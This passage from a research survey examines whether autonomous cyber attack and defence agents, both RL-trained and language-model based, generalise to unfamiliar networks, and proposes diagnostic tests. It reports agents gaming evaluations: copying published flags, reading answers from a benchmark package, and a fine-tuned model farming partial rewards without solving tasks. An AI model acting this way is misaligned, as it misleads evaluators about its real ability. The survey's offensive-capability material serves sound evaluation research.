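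Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, used attention, which gives each neighbour's message a learned weight. They trained a policy on one version of CAGE 2 and compared it with policies trained separately on versions with more or fewer user machines. The median scores were similar, but its bad episodes became worse on the versions least like its training network. They also plotted one policy's scores twice with different random seeds to show how much results can differ by chance.

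### Margins on unseen networks

King and colleagues ran a stricter test in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator in which each host has little more than a vulnerability score and a compromised flag. They trained each agent on a single random network, then tested it on 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a host.

| Agent | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
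|---|---|---|---|
| List of hosts | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| List plus a fixed-length summary of the graph | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Graph, hosts in fixed order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph, any order, nearby hosts only | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph, any order, with a view of the whole network | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Earlier graph-based design, trained with a DQN | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The best agent scored 1.9 to 4.9 times as high as the better of the two list-based agents. The paper's headline claim of more than four times holds only for 40 hosts.

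Surprisingly, one training network was enough. King and colleagues suspect that the larger network's more varied observations forced the agent to learn a more general policy. An agent that works from neighbourhoods gets 40 examples from a network of 40 hosts, so the number of training networks understates the variety in its training.

The DQN-trained design shows that an agent can be invariant and still overfit. Like the other designs, it can handle any order and any number of hosts, and it scored about as well as they did in training, but it failed on new networks of 20 and 40 hosts. King and colleagues suggest that it failed because it explored too little or because it sums over hosts.

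In CAGE 2, shuffling every host changed the invariant agents' scores by less than 2%. Adding or removing a single host usually made little difference, but both invariant agents performed poorly when the researchers added eight user machines. Their flexibility lowered their scores only slightly on the original network, where they scored −60 and −62, compared with −55 for the Cardiff entry.

In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) treated the hosts as an unordered set and used a Transformer, which relates every host to every other. They trained the agent on a new random network in each episode. A standard neural network trained the same way learned poorly, so it failed to learn as well as to generalise.

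They then tested Transformer policies trained on 10, 20 or 40 hosts on 1,000 networks of each size. The score is the average percentage of hosts that remain uncompromised. Nearly all the averages were within a point of the score for the policy trained on that size. The exception was the policy trained on 20 hosts, which scored 95.5 on networks of 40, where the policy trained on 40 scored 97.6. This means the attacker held an average of 1.8 hosts at a time instead of 0.96. There were also rare, severe failures that the averages don't show, such as the policy trained on 40 hosts scoring only 16 on one network of 10.

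This agent coped with new topologies without any information about which hosts were connected. This suggests that defending a network in Yawning Titan requires little knowledge of its topology, since restoring whichever host was just compromised is a sensible response however the hosts are connected.

### Five actions for a network of any size

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, kept the list of actions the same for networks of any size. Their extension, TERLA, uses a graph neural network to turn the state of the network into 70 numbers. The agent then chooses one of five actions: do nothing, check the least compromised host for malware, remove the intruder from the most compromised host, re-image that host, or put a decoy on it. A hand-written rule picks the target host by ranking the hosts by their alerts.

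TERLA was tested in the fourth CAGE Challenge, where five agents defend separate parts of a network. Four of the parts have up to 16 hosts and one has up to 48. Over 100 episodes, doing nothing scored −6,650 and ordinary PPO agents scored −2,825. Five separate TERLA agents scored −2,773, and a single TERLA agent deployed in all five parts scored −2,048. The shorter action list evidently didn't hurt performance, and training one agent on all five parts helped.

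However, the single agent had trained on the same five parts that it defended, so it was not tested on an unfamiliar network, even though the number of active hosts changed between episodes. Host order can also still affect the agent's actions, because the targeting rule picks the first host that fits the description. If several hosts show the same alerts, renumbering them can change which one the agent wipes.

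### From simulation to a cyber range

All of these tests took place in simulators. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested graph-based defenders, trained in simulation, on 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated tool attacked for two hours at a time. In some episodes, simulated employees also sent emails, opened files and set off false alerts. The defender could shut a host down, cut it off from other subnets or wait. The defender's penalty rose with every host that the attacker took over and every host that the defender disabled.

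The researchers trained one agent on accurate alerts and another with 1% false and 1% missed alerts. They compared these agents with a fixed rule that reacts to every alert, an agent that does nothing, and five people experienced in reading logs. The "guided" attacker ignored machines off the fastest route to its target, while the "exploratory" one chose more randomly. The table shows average costs, so lower is better.

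| Defender | Exploratory, no employees | Exploratory, employees | Guided, no employees | Guided, employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 11,020 | 10,875 | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 11,586 | 12,157 | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Trained on accurate alerts | 12,422 | 14,270 | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Trained with false and missed alerts | 7,779 | 8,597 | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| People | – | 2,875 | – | 2,956 |

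The ability to stop an attack transferred. Of the four programs, the agent trained on accurate alerts lost the least to the attacker in every condition, but it disabled so many hosts that its total cost was the highest. The agent trained on alerts with errors beat the fixed rule in every condition. Removing up to three hosts had no significant effect on any agent. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the agents can handle changes in topology, because the removed hosts were off the guided attacker's route and there were only about 30 episodes per agent.

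The programs' ability to judge which alerts to ignore transferred badly. With employees present, each check had about a 3.3% chance of raising a false alert for each type of attack step, more than three times the rate in training. Against the guided attacker, the employees' activity more than doubled the costs of the agent trained on accurate alerts, and no program did better than doing nothing. The human defenders kept costs low against both attackers because they recognised false alerts.

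The attacker's strategy had the largest effect on costs, but overfitting doesn't explain all of that effect. An agent that does nothing can't overfit, yet its costs also rose almost fourfold against the exploratory attacker, because that attacker did more damage.

Several details of the simulation were wrong. In the simulator the defender could lock the attacker out completely, but in the range the attacker's first machine lacked monitoring software by mistake, so the defender couldn't touch it. One type of alert never arrived, and some shutdown commands failed although the program treated them as successful. In some early rounds the attack tool had broken down. Nyberg and colleagues at first credited the defenders with stopping the attacks, and noticed the fault only when doing nothing worked just as well.

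The simulation included models of the network the agents later defended. The experiment therefore shows how well a policy transfers from a model to the real machines, but gives weaker evidence of how it would perform in a different organisation.

### How far the results carry over to attackers

The findings about host order carry over directly, because the equation for reordering holds for any message-passing agent whose features contain no identifiers.

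Defenders' success on new topologies is harder to carry over to attackers, because messages can pass only along connections that the agent knows about. In the row of four nodes, an attacker that controls A and has scanned nothing sees a graph with one node, and more rounds of message passing won't add server C to it. A missing connection may mean that a firewall blocks it or that the attacker hasn't scanned for it yet. The graph also depends on the agent's own scanning habits, so policy confounding is possible. Sandoval and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a defender knows the layout in advance, but add that even this may hold only partially in practice.

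Attackers also depend more than defenders on getting the whole route right. A defender that picks the right host 90% of the time may still keep most of the network safe. If an attacker needs five correct choices in a row and can't retry, the same accuracy gives it a win rate of $0.9^5$, or 59%. So the near-perfect defence after training on a single 40-host network isn't a reason to expect an attack agent to do as well.

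The defence experiments also suggest that the lack of defenders in NASimJax matters, because changing only the defender could make an agent fail on a network it had trained on.

Researchers could directly measure how having to discover the topology affects generalisation. They could train the same graph-based attack agent twice, once with the full map that Schwartz gave his agents and once with only what it has scanned, and compare the two generalisation gaps on the same held-out networks.

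## Language-model attack agents on unfamiliar networks

Agents trained only in a simulator start with no knowledge of networks, whereas a pretrained language model has learned from a vast amount of text, some of it about networks and attacks. Developers turn the model into an attack agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, and adding a program that returns each tool's output to the model and prompts it for the next step. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes this as the standard design. In NetSecGame, a prompted model won 95.1% of episodes on addresses where most of the trained agents failed, and it lost mainly by repeating invalid actions.

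### What reading and writing text changes

A language model doesn't have a fixed input or output slot for each host. It reads that a certain host runs a web server, and it writes an action that names the host. The network can therefore grow or change its addresses without making the agent rely on untrained weights. The agent also needs no new output for a new kind of weakness, because it can read a description of it. Text input isn't enough by itself, though. The DDQN in NetSecGame also read text, but after training on only five sets of addresses, it never won on the sixth.

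A model without further training on attack tasks also has no single training network where it could earn full reward by following one fixed path. That removes the cause of failure in the invented three-stage network, but the generalisation gap can't be calculated, because the formula includes an average score on the training networks and outsiders don't know which networks, tasks and solutions the training text described. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore recommends first checking whether the test tasks were already in the training text (contamination).

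Language-model agents could still overfit, though in a different form. A model that recognises a published task can recall its solution, much as the lookup table recalled the right host from its name. It may also react to the wording and order of its options, as Ondřej and colleagues suspected of their prompted model, and it can have fixed habits. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, cite a 630-session experiment in which each of five agents kept to a few of ten attack types, however the researchers worded the prompt. Such habits may not matter on a typical network but could still make an agent fail on an unusual one.

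### The Zero Energy results

The best evidence on unfamiliar networks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models on cyber ranges (simulated networks built for attack exercises). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the Institute's range The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a route planted by its designers. On 1 December, the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs.

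| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and this time did not deliberately include a route for attackers.

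The conditions helped the models in several ways. The Institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public versions. The range had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. The next version will test starts from outside and from a foothold separately.

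Two other conditions matter more for the question of overfitting. The range was new, so the models' training text can't have contained a solution to it, and the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. According to the Institute, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Training on a single network doesn't reward this kind of investigation. Zero Energy is therefore a harder test of transfer than the held-out networks in StochNASim or NASimJax, which came from the same generator as the training networks.

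It is still only one network. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5% likely for any $p$ below

$$0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

so GPT-6.2 Astra can probably solve Zero Energy at least 78% of the time. The calculation says nothing about other networks, because more runs on the same range don't add to the number of ranges.

The evaluation company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on a wider set of targets, consisting of 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement between the two models evidently extends beyond Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect score there isn't typical of its results elsewhere.

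### Memorised challenges and published solutions

Most studies of memorisation use capture-the-flag challenges, in which competitors exploit a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Players often publish their solutions after a competition, and researchers reuse the old challenges as benchmarks. These challenges are useful for studying memorisation because researchers know which solutions were public and when. However, the AI Security Institute points out that even expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several hosts.

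*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three language models on 180 challenges from 2017 to 2023 and on challenges from five 2025 competitions while these were taking place. Each model worked inside two existing agent programs and had three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the new ones. The models, including GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best, so the ratio between the two rates matters more than the rates themselves.

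Memorisation could explain the ratio, since all three models learned from text published after 2023, but the new challenges may simply have been harder. Ratings on a competition calendar suggest similar difficulty, but they apply to whole events, and Lee and colleagues concede that they can't separate the two causes. They also told one agent to rely only on reasoning, not on prior knowledge of the challenge. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (two models with 180 challenges each). This is weak evidence of memorisation, because an instruction can't erase what a model has learned, and this one may also have discouraged the use of general knowledge. Assuming the results are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

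Web access had a much clearer effect. When Lee and colleagues let the same agent search the web, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag itself. On one occasion, it installed the benchmark's software package and read the answer from it. Looking up an answer inflates the score as overfitting does, but it isn't overfitting, because the inflation doesn't come from anything the agent learned in training.

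A more recent model shows an even larger gap between old and new tasks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version that uses only vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new version was meant to tell strong models apart after the original no longer could, so some drop was likely even without memorisation.

To study how agents obtained their flags, Milner and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, for 1,435 attempts in all. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and again Claude Opus 4.8, then acted as judges and labelled each step of every attempt. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. In 72.9% of these cases, the record contained an attack that the agent had carried out, and in another 10.9%, people confirmed that the agent had worked out the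 flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, a share that ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on another. Security researchers who checked a sample of 92 without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the confirmed attacks and 86.7% of the cases without one.

Memorisation was a smaller problem than exposed flags. In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed in the test environment, and in only 17 had the agent recalled it or looked it up. In one of the 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was meant to examine, described the challenge as "well-known" and wrote down the flag.

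However, 17 is a minimum, because the audit detects recalled answers but not recalled methods. An agent that remembers a published solution and carries out its steps counts as having performed a real attack. The lookup table in the invented network would also pass, since it attacks the right hosts and the attacks work. Researchers have to change the task to detect this kind of memorisation.

### Renaming and rewriting known challenges

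Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, did so with 16 public challenges that consist of short Python programs. They wrote a tool that turns each program into 23 variants with the same behaviour and weakness. Some variants rename every variable and function. Others insert code that never affects the result, and some go through an obfuscator, which also encrypts the program's text and compresses the code. They tested nine models, four of them both with and without extra reasoning, and ran each configuration five times on every version. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

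| Change to the program | Original names | New names as well |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant conditional statements | 95.1 | 91.0 |
| Redundant functions | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| Redundant loops | 88.5 | 81.2 |
| All of these, plus comments | 64.0 | 55.7 |
| Obfuscation | 28.4 | 27.1 |

Renaming alone made hardly any difference, and combining it with redundant code lowered performance by 4 to 8 percentage points. A model that relied on variable names to recognise these challenges and recall the answers would have done much worse. Language models therefore seem to cope well with renamed variables, the counterpart of renamed hosts.

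The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret, because useless code and obfuscation would also make a program hard to read for someone who had never seen the challenge. The models made many more tool calls on the programs with combined changes, which is consistent with the code being harder to read. One could test how much of the drop comes from memorisation by making the same changes to newly written challenges that are equally easy in their original form. A larger drop on the public challenges would point to memorisation.

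The choice of challenges also limits the result. Honarvar and colleagues used only those that the models of the time could reliably solve, and three were so easy that nearly every model solved every variant. A model that can solve a challenge from scratch does not depend on memorisation, so memorisation may matter more for difficult challenges. The study also changed single programs, whereas an agent attacking a network must discover hosts and choose among them.

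### Reinforcement learning on security tasks

Researchers who fine-tune a language model on security tasks know at least that part of its training data. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) built a generator for 50 types of codebreaking challenge, which gives each challenge random keys, a random flag and a short story. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, for 250 steps. In each step, the model made eight attempts at each of four challenges, and the training method, a variant of PPO, favoured attempts that received higher rewards than the others at the same challenge.

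On new challenges from the generator, the share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. The results after training appear to cover only the easy challenges. The untrained model solved 10% of all 50 test challenges with the same tools.

Allowing eight attempts also makes a moderate success rate look high. During training, the rate per attempt rose from about 10% to 30%. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts with probability

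$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

although most of its attempts fail. That is acceptable for a puzzle on one's own computer, but a failed attack on a real network can alert its owner.

The reward also let the model score without finding the flag. A correct flag earned 1.0, but a properly formatted answer, a valid tool call and code that ran without errors could together earn another 0.8. On hard challenges the model almost never found the flag, so it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead. Muzsai and colleagues therefore trained it only on easy challenges. Agents in NASimJax similarly learned more from sparse networks, where they could reach the goal early in training.

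Since the test challenges were of the same 50 types as the training challenges, a model could do well by learning one procedure per type. Like StochNASim's test, this one uses new instances from a familiar generator. Muzsai and colleagues also report gains on two outside tests, one of 120 public challenges from six areas of security and one of 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. Llama may have been exposed to some of the public challenges before, but so would the untrained version, so contamination alone doesn't explain the improvement. Muzsai and colleagues credit the gains to better tool use and more orderly reasoning, which would help with many kinds of task. None of the tests requires the agent to find its way through a network.

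Language models can also learn by imitation. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained open-weight models on 486 recordings of agents solving challenges and reports gains of up to 9.9% on three public benchmarks. It names reinforcement learning as the next step. Milner and colleagues object that a recording qualified for the training set if it ended with the right flag, however the agent got it. A recording in which the agent happened to find an exposed flag would teach the model to look for exposed flags. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if the reward depends only on the flag.

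### A general method or familiar material

A model may score well on a new range because it has a general method for investigating networks, or because the range resembles text it was trained on. The second case is not always overfitting. Human testers also work faster on systems they have read about. By Whiteson and colleagues' standard, a model has overfitted only if relying on familiar material makes it worse on the networks where its owner wants to use it.

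The Astra models could not have memorised a solution to Zero Energy, but they may have been familiar with its parts, because the range follows common defensive practices that are widely described in public text. GPT-5.6 Sol was released as recently as July 2026 and had presumably learned from much of the same text, but it failed every attempt. Familiarity alone is therefore probably not enough, although Sol might have succeeded with more time or a different prompt. The Institute's description of original research also suggests that the Astra models used a general method. It is still unknown how much they relied on familiar parts, because the Institute tested them on only one range of this kind.

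A suitable test would use pairs of networks that require the same steps in the same order. One network would have well-known software and a conventional layout, and the other would have software written for the test and an unusual layout. The agent would receive full documentation for both. A model with a general method should do about equally well on the two, apart from reading time, while a model that depends on familiar material should do much worse on the second. With win rates close to 100%, the comparison would have to use time, cost or success within a tight budget. Human testers who are new to both sets of software could check that the two networks are equally difficult.

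For single challenges, a simpler test uses publication dates. Researchers could test two models whose training text ends at different times on challenges published in each month of a two-year period. If newer challenges are harder, both models' scores should start to fall in the same month. If the models rely on memorised solutions, each model's score should fall on challenges published after its own training text ends. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls for regularly refreshed tasks and for tests on multi-host networks with active defences. Refreshing the tasks keeps old solutions out of the test, but the comparison between models is still needed to measure how much those solutions contributed to earlier scores.

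## Tests that show whether and why an agent has overfitted

An attack agent may fail on a new network because it memorised its training networks, never learned to attack any network, ran out of steps, or faced a harder network than those it trained on. A single held-out score isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but a series of tests can separate most of them. The table lists the tests in the order in which to run them.

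| Test | What to change | What to hold fixed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent beside a random agent | Nothing | Training networks, step limit, permitted actions | Published for attack agents |
| Single changes | One feature of each training network | Policy and all other features | Renaming and rewiring published for attack agents; the full set on one agent is a proposal |
| Blind replay | The agent's access to observations | Network and starting point | Published in other fields; a proposal for attack agents |
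| Scrambled inputs | One group of inputs | The network itself | Published for robots and maze agents; a proposal for attack agents |
| Decoy | A useless host at the head of the list | All other hosts and connections | Proposal |
| Behaviour and speed | What the researcher measures | Policy and networks | Published for attack agents |
| Reference agent | The agent | Held-out networks | Published for defending agents; a proposal for attack agents |

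### Checks that many studies leave out

Studies of reinforcement learning in security often lack the evidence needed to diagnose overfitting. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological pitfalls. Counting partial cases, they found at least two pitfalls in every paper and an average of 5.8. The average is about three if only complete cases are counted. Six of the 11 pitfalls directly concern generalisation.

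| Pitfall | Why it matters here | Papers, in full | Papers, in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled | A half-trained agent can look overfitted | 28 | 19 |
| Too few training runs | The one tested agent may be a lucky or unlucky case | 38 | 6 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | The agent may be unable to tell networks apart | 20 | 20 |
| No allowance for changing opponents, software or topologies | The policy may suit only the training conditions | 23 | 13 |
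| No check of what the environment contributes | A high score may take little skill | 15 | 18 |
| Oversimplified environment | Training and test networks may share the same simplifications | 12 | 15 |

Two reviewers judged each paper independently and agreed on 81.5% of their first verdicts. Only six of the papers were about penetration testing, and McFadden and colleagues withhold results for individual papers, so the figures describe the wider field. None of the 11 pitfalls is specifically about testing an agent on its training network.

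### Has the agent learned its training networks?

The first test compares the trained agent with a random agent on the training networks. The trained agent's policy is frozen so that it stops learning, and both agents have the same step limit and list of permitted actions. If they score about the same, the trained agent has failed to learn, so it can't have overfitted yet. If the frozen agent scores high, the remaining tests are worth running. Ondřej and colleagues ran both kinds of agent in NetSecGame. Their DQNs did much worse once exploration stopped, so the win rate recorded during training is no substitute for this test.

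The random agent matters because much of a trained agent's performance can come from the simulator rather than from training. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to get past a malware detector and compared them with random choices over 20 runs. The random choices alone accounted for a large part of the performance. Attack simulators that block impossible actions help a random agent in a similar way.

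A low training score can also occur because the agent's observations don't distinguish between different situations. McFadden and colleagues retrained a published agent that looks for weaknesses in websites, then gave it separate inputs for cases that the original design had merged. The share of weaknesses it found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, but the 95% intervals overlap widely (59 to 91% and 77 to 94%), so the improvement may be due to chance. Still, it takes little effort to search an agent's records for different hosts with identical inputs. Such duplicates may have caused the trouble with the twelve-number descriptions in NetSecGame.

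Saving several versions of the agent during training and testing each one is also worthwhile. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) argues that agents in network simulators can settle on narrow tactics, or overfit to early discoveries, long before average scores reveal it, and proposes tools for observing this.

### Changing one thing at a time

The next test uses copies of the training networks, with a single feature changed in each set of copies. One set has new host names, another has a new host order, and others have new connections, more hosts, different software or a different goal. Training networks are the right starting point because the agent is known to do well on them.

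Renaming and reordering leave the attack unchanged, so a drop in score larger than chance would explain is evidence of overfitting. Even an agent designed to be invariant to these changes should be tested with both. If its score falls, an identifier has probably leaked into its inputs or into the code that breaks ties between equally good actions. The other changes can make the attack harder, so their results need to be compared with those of a reference agent.

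Simon and colleagues followed this principle in NASimJax. They varied only the density of connections and fixed the number of hosts, the share of sensitive hosts and the frequency of exploitable software, so they limit their conclusions about generalisation to changes in topology.

The size of the change also matters. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested robot-control models that had scored over 90% on a standard benchmark whose test tasks were almost identical to the training tasks. When an object was moved more than 0.2 units from its usual place, two of the three models failed every time. The third still succeeded sometimes, up to about 0.4 units. For an attack agent, one could swap two hosts in the list, then four, then shuffle them all. A gradual decline in performance would suggest that the agent relies a little on many positions, while a sudden drop would suggest that it relies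 heavily on a few.

Deciding which features to vary is harder than varying them. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists. It recommends writing down in advance what is uncertain about the real network, such as its layout, users and likely attackers, and building simulators in which all of these are easy to change. It also warns about simulator artefacts, which are regularities that exist only in the simulation. An agent that learns one may do very well in training and behave unpredictably on a real network. The advice is expert opinion about defending agents, and the paper shares four authors with the review of pitfalls, so the two are not independent.

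Turn order is an artefact of this kind. In many simulators the attacker and the defender take turns, which they don't do on a real network. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders for a small version of the CAGE 2 network, where the best possible score is 0. Defenders trained to move first scored −17.2 when they moved first and −72.7 when the attacker did. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8 in that order, so the order itself was not harder. Turn order doesn't matter to an attack agent that is alone in the network, but it will once simulators include active defenders.

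### Does the agent use what it observes?

In a blind replay, the tester records the agent's actions in a winning episode and sends them to the same network again, ignoring the responses. In a simulator without randomness, the replay always reproduces the win, even if the agent scanned carefully and had a good reason for every action. A successful replay therefore shows that a fixed sequence of actions can win on that network, but not that the agent's policy is a fixed sequence.

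In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), an agent used detailed flow measurements to learn how to change the drag in a physical flow. The researchers then replayed its recorded actions five times without observations and got about the same average performance, as long as the conditions matched, even though the measurements had greatly helped the agent find those actions. Fixed sequences can also score well in games. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Brute, which replays its best sequence so far, beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 deterministic Atari games.

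The replay says more about the policy when chance plays a part. If each exploit fails 10% of the time and a win takes six exploits, a blind replay wins in

$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

of attempts. An agent that wins 95% must be reacting to failures. One that wins only about 53% is probably following a fixed path, because it does no better than its own recording. As with sticky actions in Atari games, passing this test doesn't rule out memorisation of the network.

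Another test compares the agent's action sequences on new networks with those from training. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) does this for a robot, using a score that is high when a sequence is much closer to one training sequence than to the next closest. With distracting objects in view, most of the close matches were to a single training sequence, as though the robot had a default routine. For an attack agent, the comparison should identify hosts by list position. If the agent attacks positions 3, 7 and 2 in turn, as it did in training, on a network where the hosts in those positions have different roles, it is repeating the training sequence.

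Scrambling inputs shows which information the agent depends on. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and corrupts one group of inputs at a time, such as services, connections or the record of past scans. Replacement values from another training network at the same stage of an attack are better than zeros or noise, which may disrupt the agent merely because they are unfamiliar. If the score drops, the agent was using that group, but if it stays the same, the agent either ignores the group or can get the same information from other inputs.

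If changing an input leaves an agent's score the same, that is a good sign only when the input should not matter. Zhou and colleagues replaced their robots' instructions with meaningless characters, and the robots made almost the same movements as before. When they removed the object a robot was supposed to pick up, the robot grasped at the empty space. On the ordinary benchmark, ignoring the instructions had looked like robustness to changes in wording. An attack agent that wins just as often with scrambled connection data may likewise have learned nothing about how the subnets connect.

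Looking inside the agent is a weaker test than changing its inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that agents trained on the video game Pong used the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. Their performance dropped when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect a decision, did not reveal this reliance. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to attend to everything they should.

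The decoy test checks whether the agent has learned the shortcut of attacking the first reachable host in the list. The researcher adds a decoy at the top of the host list. The decoy should look like an ordinary host and be reachable, but give the attacker no access to other hosts. If the simulator blocks attacks that cannot work, the decoy also needs a real weakness, or the agent will be unable to attack it.

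Adding a decoy host at the head of the list moves every other host down one position, which could by itself disrupt an agent that reads hosts by position. The test therefore needs a control in which the decoy is in the same place but unreachable. An agent that habitually attacks the first reachable host will attack the reachable decoy but do well in the control. An agent that has memorised positions will do badly in both. A second control, with the reachable decoy at the end of the list, shows whether the agent attacks the decoy regardless of its position.

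### Behaviour and speed

Two agents with the same win rate can behave very differently. LLM-BERT's win rate in NetSecGame barely changed, but its wins were much slower. Simon and colleagues point out that the share of solved networks doesn't measure efficiency, stealth or the quality of the attack path.

The average number of steps per win can mislead because it leaves out the losses, so an agent that wins only on the easiest networks will look fast. It is better to plot the share of networks won within 10 steps, 20 steps and so on, then repeat the test with a much higher step limit. If the agent then wins on the networks it had lost, its rule transfers but is slow, and if it remains stuck, more time won't help.

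Researchers can use the action-type signatures from NetSecGame or the listed action sequences from StochNASim to see how the agent spends its steps. Hicks and colleagues recommend recording, directly from the simulator, which hosts are attacked, how often and in what way. Average reward is a poor guide because the agent has been trained to maximise it.

Landolt (2025), in *Adaptive Strategy Learning for Offensive Cyber Agents*, a master's thesis at the Eastern Switzerland University of Applied Sciences (OST), looked at how varied an agent's actions are. He trained attack agents with PPO and several types of neural network, then compared their entropy:

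$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of action $a$. An agent that uses six actions equally has an entropy of 2.58 bits. One that uses a single action 90% of the time and the other five 2% each has an entropy of 0.70 bits. The agent with self-attention (learned weights on its inputs) had the highest entropy. The others relied heavily on specific actions and earned little reward in the test scenario.

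Low entropy can thus be a warning sign, but high entropy doesn't prove skill, because a random agent has the highest entropy. In StochNASim, the agent with the most even mix of actions also took the most steps. Checking whether the mix changes with the situation is more useful. A capable agent should scan when it knows little about a host and exploit when it knows enough, so its choices should vary a lot over an episode but little among similar situations. Nobody seems to have used this pattern to test attack agents for overfitting.

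### Is the new network harder?

A loss can be blamed on the agent only if the network can be beaten. NASimJax generates only networks that can be. For other simulators, a search program with full knowledge of the network can look for a route to the goal. Another test is to train a new agent on that network alone. If it wins, the network can be beaten, but if it loses, the network may still be beatable.

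Difficulty is a separate matter. To measure it, train a reference agent in the same way as the original, but on networks of the new kind, and test both on the same held-out networks. If $A$ is the original agent's score on its training networks, $B$ its score on the held-out networks and $F$ the reference agent's score there, the drop splits into two parts:

$$A - B = (A - F) + (F - B)$$

The first part reflects difficulty, and the second reflects a failure to transfer. The reference agent should train on many networks of the new kind, not just the test networks. Otherwise it can memorise the test networks and skip the scans, and $F - B$ will partly reflect scanning that even a flawless general policy would have to do.

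Experiments by McFadden and colleagues show why this matters, although they did not split their results this way. They trained CAGE 2 defenders against one of two scripted attackers and tested them against the other.

| Trained against | Tested against B-Line | Tested against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-Line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |

A raw drop in score can overstate or understate overfitting when opponents differ in difficulty. Defenders trained against B-Line scored 85.1 points lower against Meander than against B-Line. But even defenders trained against Meander scored only −61.0 against it, so 42.0 points of the drop come from Meander being the harder opponent and 43.1 from a failure to transfer. Defenders trained against Meander scored only 18.0 points lower against B-Line, but because B-Line is easier, that drop hides most of their overfitting. They scored 60.0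 points below the defenders trained against B-Line.

A similar experiment used agents that look for weaknesses in websites. Agents trained only on sites that don't filter their input found 88.7% of the weaknesses on such sites and 29.8% on sites that do. Agents trained on both kinds found 88.5% and 41.1%. So about 48 points of the first group's 58.9-point drop came from the filtered sites being harder, and about 11 came from not having trained on them.

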